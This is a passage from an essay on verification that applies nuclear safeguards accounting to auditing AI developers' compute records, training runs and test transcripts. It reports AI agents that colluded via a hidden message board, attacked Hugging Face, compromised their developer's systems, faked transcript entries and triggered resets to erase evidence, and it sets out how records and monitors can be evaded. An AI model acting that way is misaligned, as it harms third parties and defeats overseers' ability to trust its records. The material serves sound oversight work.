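The verifier first decides how many false alarms she can tolerate. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (σ) of 80 kg and nothing is missing, material unaccounted for (MUF) will exceed 1.645σ, or about 132 kg, in 5% of years. If she accepts that rate, she sets her alarm at 132 kg. A real loss must exceed the alarm level by another 1.645σ to have a 95% chance of triggering it, so the smallest loss she can reliably detect is 3.29σ, or about 263 kg. That is about 33 times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, which is roughly what a state would need for one bomb.

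| Plutonium actually missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The IAEA once used this formula to set realistic goals for its inspectors. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied it to the planned Rokkasho plant in Japan and got 246 kg. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) reports that the agency later stopped using the measure, and suggests that it may have wanted to hide an embarrassing number. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a critic of these plants, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his opinion. The expected error hasn't improved since Miller's paper.

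The 8 kg figure may be too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the American non-proliferation research group NPEC, reproduces estimates that a 20-kiloton weapon needs only 3 to 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on the builder's skill.

Lyman thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport security does. This would help detect losses of 100 or 200 kg. But to catch an 8 kg loss 95% of the time at this plant, inspectors would have to set the alarm threshold so low that the alarm would also go off in 94% of the years when nothing was missing.

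An operator can divert plutonium without falsifying any records by removing some, accurately recording what is left, and letting the shortfall pass as measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). Alternatively, the operator can leave the old figures in the books. The accounts then balance, but a container holds less than the amount on its label, and only an inspector who measures that container will notice. The agency also watches for "MUF tuners", entries such as unverified waste or decay losses that an operator can adjust until the balance looks right.

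### Shorter periods, seals and cameras

More frequent balances reduce the amount of material in each one. A weekly balance at the same plant would cover about 154 kg. If the error stayed at 1% of that, the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 5 kg. Miller found that weekly stocktaking could catch the sudden removal of 8 kg.

A full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so operators leave the plant running and estimate what is inside it. This method, called near-real-time accountancy, adds estimation errors of its own. It is also weaker against slow theft, because someone who takes 8 kg over a year removes about 150 grams a week, far below the weekly error. Adding the weeks together helps if the errors are independent, since many will cancel out. In that best case, the smallest detectable loss over the year is about 36 kg. If the same instrument errs in the same direction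 every week, the smallest detectable loss rises back towards 263 kg.

An inspector who measures a container once and seals it doesn't have to measure it again while the seal holds. Cameras can show whether material left by an undeclared route, but neither seals nor cameras make the plutonium in the pipes easier to measure.

Two cases in Lyman's paper show how slow this accounting can be. At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, powder stuck to the insides of the sealed work chambers, and by 1994 MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The operator's detectors could measure this residue only to within about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium. The IAEA wanted the chambers cut open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and in November 1996 it announced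 that MUF was below 10 kg. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant that claimed to have near-real-time accountancy, solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a pipe. The plant's accountants were the first to notice a problem, in March 2005, eight months after the leak began.

### North Korea's plutonium

In North Korea, inspectors had no earlier inventory to start a balance from. The country brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992 and sent the IAEA its initial declaration in May. It said it had separated plutonium only once at its reprocessing plant, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods, and it showed inspectors the product. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) gives the weight as less than 100 grams, while *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives it as about 100 grams, too little for even a crude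 bomb. Officials also told the agency's director, Hans Blix, about an experiment in 1975–77 that had yielded a few grams, according to the IAEA (1993).

The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste to date the reprocessing. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again in the separated plutonium. If the separation is perfect, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 after *t* years is 2^(*t*/14.35) − 1, or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If all the plutonium had come from one operation in 1990, every sample should have given the same date.

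North Korea's declared records did not match the measurements. According to IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' group, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded from the differing amounts of americium that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea denied this.

Comparing the plutonium with its waste supported the same conclusion. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so a batch of plutonium should match the waste left over from making it. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) lists mismatches between the plutonium, the waste and the declared history of the fuel. *Presentations by David Albright* (Albright, 2000) compares the agency's situation to finding one red glove and one yellow one, which meant there had to be two more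 gloves somewhere.

This was strong evidence against the declaration, but it did not show how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, whether "grams or kilograms". Albright thought there might be enough for one or two weapons. Inspectors needed the rest of the waste to narrow the range.

American satellite photographs showed two structures of a type that usually holds nuclear waste. North Korea had left both out of its declaration and tried to disguise them with trees. In September 1992 inspectors asked to see one of them, but North Korean officials took them to a coal plant instead. After waiting a weekend, the inspectors got into the right building without their equipment and saw what looked like a single storey under military control. Later information indicated another level underground.

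North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a hostile country. The agency replied that its doubts had started with its own analysis of North Korean samples, and that it couldn't then ignore the photographs. North Korea still refused the special inspection, and the Security Council merely invited it to comply when the case got there. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it would have taken effect.

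Inspectors had one more chance to reconstruct the reactor's history, because it still contained about 8,000 fuel rods, which North Korea said had mostly been there since startup. Inspectors could have tested this claim by measuring the rods' radioactivity, since rods that had spent less time in the reactor would suggest that an earlier load had gone for reprocessing. The IAEA asked North Korea to unload the rods in a way that preserved the record of where each had been. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded them hurriedly and in no useful order. An agreement with the United States that October froze the programme but postponed the inspections for years. As of 2022, the agency still had not been able to verify the original declaration (IAEA, 2022).

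### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa faced the same examination with a very different result. In 1991 the IAEA's board told the agency to verify that the country's initial declaration was complete. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The inspectors therefore had to verify the dismantling as well as the declared stock.

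The weapons used highly enriched uranium, so the main question was how much the country's pilot enrichment plant had ever made. Enrichment separates natural uranium into a product rich in uranium-235 and a much larger amount of leftover material, called tails. It creates no uranium-235, so the uranium-235 that went in must equal the total in the product, the tails and any losses. Inspectors used old operating records to reconstruct the plant's production, then compared the result with the declaration.

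An example with invented figures shows why this balance can't be exact. Suppose a plant took in 100,000 kg of natural uranium containing 710 kg of uranium-235. Its operator declares 400 kg of product at 90% enrichment, which accounts for 360 kg of the uranium-235, and reports that the remaining 350 kg is in the tails, at a concentration of about 0.35%. If the true concentration in the tails is 0.33%, roughly 20 kg more uranium-235 must have gone into the product. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg, so an error of about 0.02 percentage points in measuring the tails can conceal most of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb.

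Richard Hooper, who managed the agency's Programme 93+2, contrasts South Africa with North Korea in an article for the IAEA (2003). A state must supply any relevant operating records that still exist, but inspectors may also need access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide. South Africa provided this access throughout a long and difficult process. North Korea cooperated well at first, then much less as problems surfaced.

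Access to people matters because old records contain oddities. If a log shows that the plant ran for a month and made nothing, an inspector can ask an engineer who worked there what happened, then look for the repair bill he mentions. Without the engineer, the month remains suspicious even if there was an innocent explanation. In 1993 the agency concluded that the declared uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced. Hooper calls the exercise successful, but this finding did not prove that no small quantity was missing, and nobody could remeasure what had passed through the plant in the 1970s and 1980s.

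### Balancing computing use against transcripts

An AI evaluator needs a measurable resource that every test has to use and that somebody records separately from the transcripts. The best candidate is computing, because every test run uses chip time and tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), whether or not anyone keeps its transcript.

| Record | What it measures | Who usually keeps it | What it can miss |
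|---|---|---|---|
| Usage meter | Tokens that each account sends to and receives from a model | The developer | Tests on a copy of the model outside the metered service |
| Bill | Charges for rented chips or for use of a model | The seller, such as a cloud company | Work on the developer's own machines |
| Job scheduler log | Which job ran on which chips, and for how long | Whoever runs the computers | What the model did during the job |

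The evaluator would first define what the comparison covers, as nuclear inspectors do, by listing the models, user accounts, computers and dates. Next she would make sure that the meter total and the transcript total are measured the same way. An AI agent often rereads its whole history at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript contains 100,000 tokens, but a meter that counts the rereading records more than 2.5 million. After correcting for this, she can subtract one total from the other.

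In an invented example, a developer's meter shows 4.0 billion tokens for a month of testing after these corrections, and the transcripts the developer supplies contain 3.4 billion. The gap is 0.6 billion tokens, or 15% of the metered total.

Declared records can fall short of measured usage for many innocent reasons. Some runs may have crashed before saving a transcript. The developer may have used the same account to run a second model that grades the answers, or another team may have used the account. The system may have discarded the model's written reasoning after metering it. But the developer may also have left out runs in which the model did something alarming, or an entire round of tests with a stronger elicitation method. A model with permission to delete files could also have removed some transcripts.

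Suppose the developer produces error logs for 350 million tokens of crashed runs and bills for 200 million tokens of marking. That leaves 50 million tokens unexplained, which is just over 1% of the total but enough for 250 missing runs at 200,000 tokens each. Forty missing runs would use only 8 million tokens, or 0.2%. A small percentage can therefore hide the runs the evaluator is looking for, just as it can hide missing material at a large plutonium plant.

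The verifier has an advantage over a nuclear inspector because tokens can be counted exactly. Once both sides agree on what to count, the account should balance exactly, as it would for a store of numbered fuel assemblies. The verifier therefore has no reason to allow a 1% margin of error and can ask the developer to explain every job that contributes to a discrepancy. The verifier should also check some of these explanations. Otherwise, a developer could easily balance the account by attributing missing tokens to "crashed runs", just as a nuclear operator could attribute missing material to unverified waste.

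A developer may own the meter that records its computing use as well as the transcripts of its tests. Comparing the two will catch carelessness and clumsy deletion, but a determined developer could alter both. A cloud company's bill is better evidence because the cloud company has its own reasons to keep it accurate, though the bill is less independent if the cloud company has invested in the developer. No bill will show tests that the developer ran under an account it never disclosed.

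### Verifying training runs

The same approach can test a developer's account of how it trained a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 4.2 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

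If the scheduler shows 6 million chip-hours for the project, the developer has 1.8 million to explain. Failed attempts and small experiments might account for them, or there might be a second model. The estimate is rough because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the share varies from run to run. Training the finished model on another billion tokens about virology, for example, would take only about 420 chip-hours, far less than the estimate's margin of error.

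Researchers have therefore looked for ways to verify individual runs as well as totals. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save evidence of the model held in their memory. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would later take some chips and check whether a declared run accounts for the saved evidence. Governments would track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

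Inspectors could more easily test whether a developer has declared all its runs if they sampled from a list of chips instead of the developer's list of runs. If a secret run used a tenth of all the chips throughout the period under review, inspectors who examined 30 chips at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one that it used. They could still miss a short run on a few chips.

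An evaluator can check that a declared run produced a given model by repeating parts of the run. The developer supplies the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the evaluator retrains from one checkpoint to see whether she reaches the next. Jia and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), and other researchers soon found ways to forge such proofs. Forgeries are hard to detect partly because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. The evaluator has to allow some tolerance, and a forger can keep discrepancies within it, much as a plutonium thief can hide a theft within material unaccounted for (MUF).

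In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added further checks. One tests whether the model does better on data it has just seen, a temporary effect that helps reveal whether the developer trained on the declared data in the declared order. Their methods caught all the published attacks on the earlier scheme. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) addressed the tolerance itself. They recorded how the first computer rounded its intermediate results and used that record to reproduce training exactly across three types of chip. The language model in their experiments had 117 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

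Most of this is still some way from practical use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe several overlapping ways to monitor large-scale computing, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They found the combination promising but warned that many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to show Apollo records of its training runs. To check whether those records account for all the computing OpenAI used, Apollo would also need a total, preferably from someone other than OpenAI.

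Even perfect computing records would leave a gap that nuclear inspectors don't face, because copying a model leaves no shortfall in the developer's accounts. Running the copy takes chips, but those chips may be in another country and recorded in someone else's accounts.

The other gap is that ability, unlike uranium-235, isn't conserved. A better prompt or a new tool can increase it without further training. Two training runs of the same size can also produce models with very different abilities, so an evaluator can't work out what a model can do from the amount of computing used to train it. But she can use the accounts to find work that the developer hasn't explained. In the invented example, the last 50 million tokens would come with dates, account names and job numbers, and she could ask for the transcript of each job.

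## Measuring how much of the record has been handed over

Computing records can show that transcripts are missing, but not what was in them. To estimate what share of the important events her transcripts cover, an evaluator needs a list of those events from another source. She can then pick events from the list at random and check whether each one appears in her transcripts.

Financial auditors use tracing to find out whether a company has left sales out of its books. They take delivery notes from the warehouse and look for each delivery in the sales ledger. If they started from the ledger and looked for the delivery notes instead, they would learn only whether the recorded sales were real.

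With a developer's transcripts, the work goes like this:

1. The evaluator finds out how the developer selected the records it supplied, including the search terms, dates, models and accounts.
2. She gets a second source that covers the same events, preferably one that a different system or team produced.
3. Once the developer has handed over its transcripts, she draws a random sample from the second source.
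4. She looks for each sampled item in the transcripts.
5. She reports the share she found, with a margin of error, and asks the developer about every item she couldn't find.

The selection rule matters because a developer can follow a reasonable-sounding rule and still leave out the worst cases. For example, the developer might truthfully say that it supplied every run its monitoring software flagged. That set would omit any dangerous behaviour the software did not flag, which is probably what the evaluator most wants to see.

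She should also keep her sample secret until she has received the transcripts. A developer that knew which 100 events she would look for could supply those and little else. If the developer responds to a poor result by sending more transcripts, she needs a new sample for the same reason.

For an ordinary capability evaluation, the second source might be the job scheduler's list of test runs, or engineers' messages to one another about their results. The second source can have gaps, as long as they aren't the same gaps as in the transcripts.

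### The Hugging Face investigation

Outside investigators used this method at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

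Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another non-profit. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI added the last question.

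OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the investigators read came from 7 July or later. OpenAI said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to the software store and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had no remit to check whether a model had gained that access earlier.

Under these terms, the investigators could not examine the unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Nor could they ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour.

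According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had recently said that outside experts investigating such incidents should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't run the main model, an unreleased research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't repeat the test, or change the instructions to see whether the model would behave differently. They had to work from records, which made it more important to know how many were missing.

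### Three visits and three sets of transcripts

The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they ended up with six days and much more evidence.

| Visit | Transcripts supplied | Message-board data |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then the full set of about 1.2 million late on the last day |
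| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 in all | The same 1.2 million entries |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, some of which they already had, for a total of about 1,300 | The same 1.2 million entries |

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff retrieved it. After the first visit, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the transcripts together or what was missing. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data that would resolve this, but said they would go ahead without it if they could describe the limitation clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying it would need much more time to assemble everything they had asked for.

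On the second visit, they learned that OpenAI had made its selection by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains or of particular vulnerabilities. This is a sensible way to find intrusions but a bad way to learn how the agents organised themselves, because an agent that spent its time planning or passing on files might never match.

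The second source was the message board. Most of its 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit the board's length limit, but the investigators also identified about 63,000 ordinary messages. In a random sample of 100 of these, they judged that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of those 15.

Three out of 15 is 20%, but with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 48%. Even the top of that range was alarming, because it meant that more than half of the relevant activity was missing.

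OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and identified who wrote six of the 15 messages. The interval for six out of 15 runs from about 16% to 68%, so the small sample no longer proved that most of the activity was missing. The correction also shows that tracing can miss an item because the search was poor. An evaluator should therefore search again by another method before accusing anyone of withholding a record.

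OpenAI settled this with a larger sample of 2,000 messages. It kept the about 300 that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face and traced 25% of them to an agent in the supplied set. The larger sample narrows the interval to about 20% to 30%, though the true share was probably slightly higher because this search also missed some matches. The investigators therefore had records of perhaps a quarter of the activity they were trying to explain.

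The investigators had warned in their draft of 7 August that they might be missing important events. On 12 August OpenAI sent back its replication and invited them to return and examine a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for this, since it could have disputed a sample of 15. But the sequence is also a good reason to measure how incomplete a record is. When the investigators complained in general terms after the first visit, they got more time with the same transcripts. After the gap was measured, they got about a thousand new ones.

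### How complete the final set was

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. An outsider can understand this rule and work out which transcripts it would miss.

The investigators repeated the test with 100 messages from those dates. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote the message. They matched six more to an agent in the set, or to a script such an agent had written, but could not find the action. The remaining message had no known author.

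These results support two estimates. The first is the share of the board's traffic that came from agents whose transcripts were in the set, which is 99 out of 100, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 95.3%. The second is the share of the activity itself that was on record, which is 93 out of 100, with a lower bound of about 87%. Wijk and colleagues put the first figure at "well over 95%" and the second at a bit over 90%. Both are fair as best guesses, but the sample alone can't rule out a first figure only just above 95%. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of messages came from agents in the set, they would have had to trace 299 messages without a failure.

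Some transcripts stopped too early. In one case, a message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended. Other stretches were lost when an agent's container, the sealed environment it worked in, reset to an earlier state. One agent found its own messages on the board but had no memory of sending them. The investigators separately estimated from the timing of the resets that 3–4% of the agents' activity had been lost this way, which fits the tracing result reasonably well.

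A missing 1% or 7% of the record isn't necessarily a random sample. Some agents tried to trigger resets to wipe evidence of cheating from their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but in a case like this, the agents with the most to hide are the most likely to be missing. An evaluator should therefore follow up on each untraced item, even when the overall share handed over looks high.

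The sample of messages also could not include agents that read the board but never wrote on it, or agents that took part in the attack but communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' messages through the software store, and the investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. They also knew that some agents had passed files through outside services. Most importantly, the sample covered only 7 to 13 July, so it can't establish anything about May or the days after the 13th.

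The investigators needed to date the sampled messages, but the agents' individual actions had no recorded times, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock, then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Every estimate was within a few minutes of the true time. Asking for 20 exact answers is an easy way to check a method when the inspected party can't or won't supply the whole record.

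OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board that the investigators compared. If it had removed both an agent's transcript and that agent's messages from the board, the investigators would still have traced everything they sampled and suspected nothing. The agents might also have altered the board. Some had administrator access to the computers that held it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied its contents.

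I would not make too much of this in the present case.

OpenAI handed over the full board on the first visit, before anyone had used it to test the transcripts. OpenAI would have struggled to falsify 1.2 million entries and a thousand transcripts consistently in a few days. With an OpenAI researcher, the investigators also examined the roughly 18.8 million other entries in the part of the software store that held the board, and found nothing that looked like deliberate messages. The check was still only partly independent, and a source that OpenAI had never held, such as Hugging Face's own logs, would have made it stronger.

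The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the margin of error. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They had previously thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also discovered on that visit that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts. Cotra told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the team understood how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day in the building.

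### The terms of publication and the criticism

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language. It could redact any other non-public information, and where it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording to show readers that something had been removed. The three investigators saw the material that OpenAI cut. Their statement at the start of the published report says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

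The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, which paraphrases the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, and of how often containers reset. That last redaction hides part of the investigators' reasoning for their estimate that 3–4% of activity was lost. Readers have to take that figure on trust, though they can check the arithmetic of the tracing test themselves.

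METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits that the investigators valued at about $400,000 and spent on an OpenAI model that did most of the reading. OpenAI both redacted drafts and commented on them, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. This admission is unusually frank for an auditor, and it is a reason to trust the investigators' numbers more than their tone.

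The critics mostly objected to the investigation's scope. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is Greenblatt's boss, told The Indian Express that it covered a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the argument that trade secrets justify limiting outside access. She said outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

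OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covers the full period, including the months before the attack, but the METR and Redwood team hadn't seen it and had no remit to confirm it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also leaves out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of everything outside one week in July.

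Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. OpenAI responds that it invited the researchers in, supported publication and set a precedent for the industry. The investigators largely agree, and describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and helpful.

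The critics are right that the scope was too narrow, and no amount of helpfulness within the agreed week makes up for that. Their complaints are less damaging to the findings about that week, because the investigators measured how much of the record they had, published the figure and listed what they couldn't see. Readers may still take "well over 95%" to describe the whole incident, when it describes one message board over seven days.

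### How many transcripts to read

An evaluator who knows she has most of the records must still check whether they are sound, and there may be far too many to read. Many of the transcripts from OpenAI ran to millions of tokens each. Inspectors of nuclear stores have the same problem with containers and use a simple formula to decide how many to open.

Suppose that an evaluator has N transcripts and that somebody has altered d of them. If she reads n at random, each altered transcript has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping her. The chance that all d escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If she can accept a chance b of missing every one, she needs to read about

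n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

With 1,300 transcripts, 13 of them altered, and a 5% chance of missing them all, n is about 268. She doesn't know d in advance, so she has to choose the smallest number of alterations that would matter to her conclusion, and n depends heavily on that choice.

| Altered transcripts out of 1,300 | Number to read if she always recognises an alteration | Number to read if she recognises half |
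|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,235 | Impossible |
| 13 | 268 | 535 |
| 130 | 30 | 59 |

The right-hand column is more realistic. A reader who recognises only half of the altered transcripts she reads must read about twice as many transcripts as one who recognises them all. Sampling is a good defence against widespread falsification but a poor one against a single well-chosen alteration, because she could read all 1,300 transcripts and still have only an even chance of catching it.

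For nuclear inspectors, d, the number of containers tampered with, depends on how a thief would work. In a hypothetical store of 200 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a thief who wanted 8 kg could empty four, and an inspector would have to check about 106 containers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the thief instead took half the contents of eight containers, checking 63 would be enough, but the inspector would need an instrument that could tell a half-full container from a full one. Spreading the theft across more containers therefore reduces the number the inspector has to check but requires more precise measurements. A developer that wanted to falsify transcripts would face a similar choice between rewriting a few completely and changing one line in each of many.

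Unlike nuclear inspectors, an AI evaluator can have software read everything. The investigators at OpenAI did this, running twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour over the full set. In theory, this is far better than sampling. If a model detects each altered transcript half the time, its chance of missing all 13 is one in 8,192.

That calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent, and they usually aren't. A model that fails to recognise one kind of tampering will probably fail to recognise it every time, and then having it read all 1,300 transcripts is no better than having it read ten. At OpenAI, an early search for deception missed the faked entries. The investigators came across some in follow-up work, wrote a search specifically for tampering and found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts. If human readers could recognise such entries reliably, they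 would have needed to read only about 40 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one. For a large collection, it therefore makes sense to have software search everything and people read a small random sample to learn what the software is missing.

### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Inspectors spent more than ten years judging whether Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was complete, with nothing as convenient as a message board to check it against. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and 41 facilities at 23 sites. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

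The OPCW could verify this part well, because inspectors could weigh and test what Syria had declared. To find out what Syria had left out, it set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014. The team compared the declaration with the other evidence it could get, mainly site samples, interviews with officials and documents the government chose to provide. When something didn't fit, the team recorded an "outstanding issue" and asked for an explanation.

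Syria often responded by amending the declaration. In 2014 it added a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans, and by 2021 it had made 17 amendments. An amendment may be an honest correction, since large military programmes do lose track of things, or it may admit only enough to account for the latest evidence. One sign of which it is is whether it comes before or after inspectors find something. Around the start of 2015, for example, samples from a military research site contained traces of chemicals linked to the nerve agents sarin and VX that Syria's declaration didn't explain.

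The strongest evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete came from the victims of a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, which the government denied. If the investigators were right, Syria had either kept some sarin or its ingredients in 2013 or made more since.

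By late 2024 the assessment team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. Some of the 19 still open concerned possible undeclared production, and weapons whose fate nobody could establish.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, went to Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began visiting sites in March. The OPCW had information about more than 100 places that might have been connected with the weapons programme, several times the number Assad's government had declared. By the autumn of 2025 its teams had visited about 20 locations, most of them undeclared, and had collected thousands of documents.

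The inspectors had been right to refuse for a decade to accept the declaration as complete, but they were much less able to say how much was missing. A list of 26 issues can't show this, because it includes only what the team happened to notice, and one issue might come from a lost invoice and another from a secret factory. The figure of 100 locations may be too high, because the sites are only suspected and some may turn out to be ordinary laboratories or empty warehouses.

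Inspectors could in principle do with the old government's papers what the investigators did at OpenAI, drawing production batches or sites at random from the archives and checking how many appear in the 2013 declaration. But the surviving papers are unlikely to be a fair sample. People had years to destroy documents, looters got into some sites after the government fell, and Israel said its air strikes in December 2024 had hit chemical weapons. Arias warned at the time that strikes could destroy evidence. If officials were most careful to burn records of what they had hidden, a sample of the remaining papers would make the declaration look more complete than it was.

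## Testing whether records and instruments are genuine

Even a complete set of records can be false. Someone may have invented a record, changed it after the event, or staged the scene that an instrument accurately recorded. Each of these needs its own check.

| Failure | Weapons example | AI example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged record | A letter about a sale that never happened | A transcript of a test that nobody ran | Compare it with genuine records of the same kind, and with facts the forger didn't control |
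| True record, later altered | A logbook with one month rewritten | A transcript with a dangerous answer cut out | Seal it early, and compare it with a copy held elsewhere |
| Faithful record from a deceived instrument | Film from a camera with a photograph of the store in front of its lens | An accurate log of a test on the wrong model | Control the instrument and its surroundings, and measure the same thing another way |

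The wrong check can be worse than none. For example, an inspector who seals a forged letter only protects the forgery from tampering.

### The Niger letters

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments accused Iraq of seeking uranium in Africa. The IAEA asked for the evidence in December 2002. In February it received copies of letters that appeared to record a deal for Niger to sell Iraq hundreds of tonnes of uranium.

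Inspectors compared the format, contents and signatures of the letters with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and checked the letters against public facts. One letter from October 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from the president, cited the constitution of 1965, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999. The inspectors found some of these mistakes with ordinary internet searches. Iraq also gave the IAEA an account of its dealings with Niger, including an official's visit in February 1999 that Iraq thought might have started the rumours. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed.

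A forger can copy a letterhead from a real letter, but he also has to get every name, date and law right. An AI evaluator can look for the same kind of mistake in a transcript. If a transcript dated March mentions a software release from May, either somebody wrote at least part of it later or the clock that dated it was wrong.

The forged letters came from Iraq's accusers, so a verifier needs to test evidence that incriminates the inspected party as strictly as evidence in its favour. The finding of forgery discredited only the letters. The British government said its own claim that Iraq had sought uranium abroad rested on other intelligence, and an official British review in 2004 called that claim well founded. American inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that it had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

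### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

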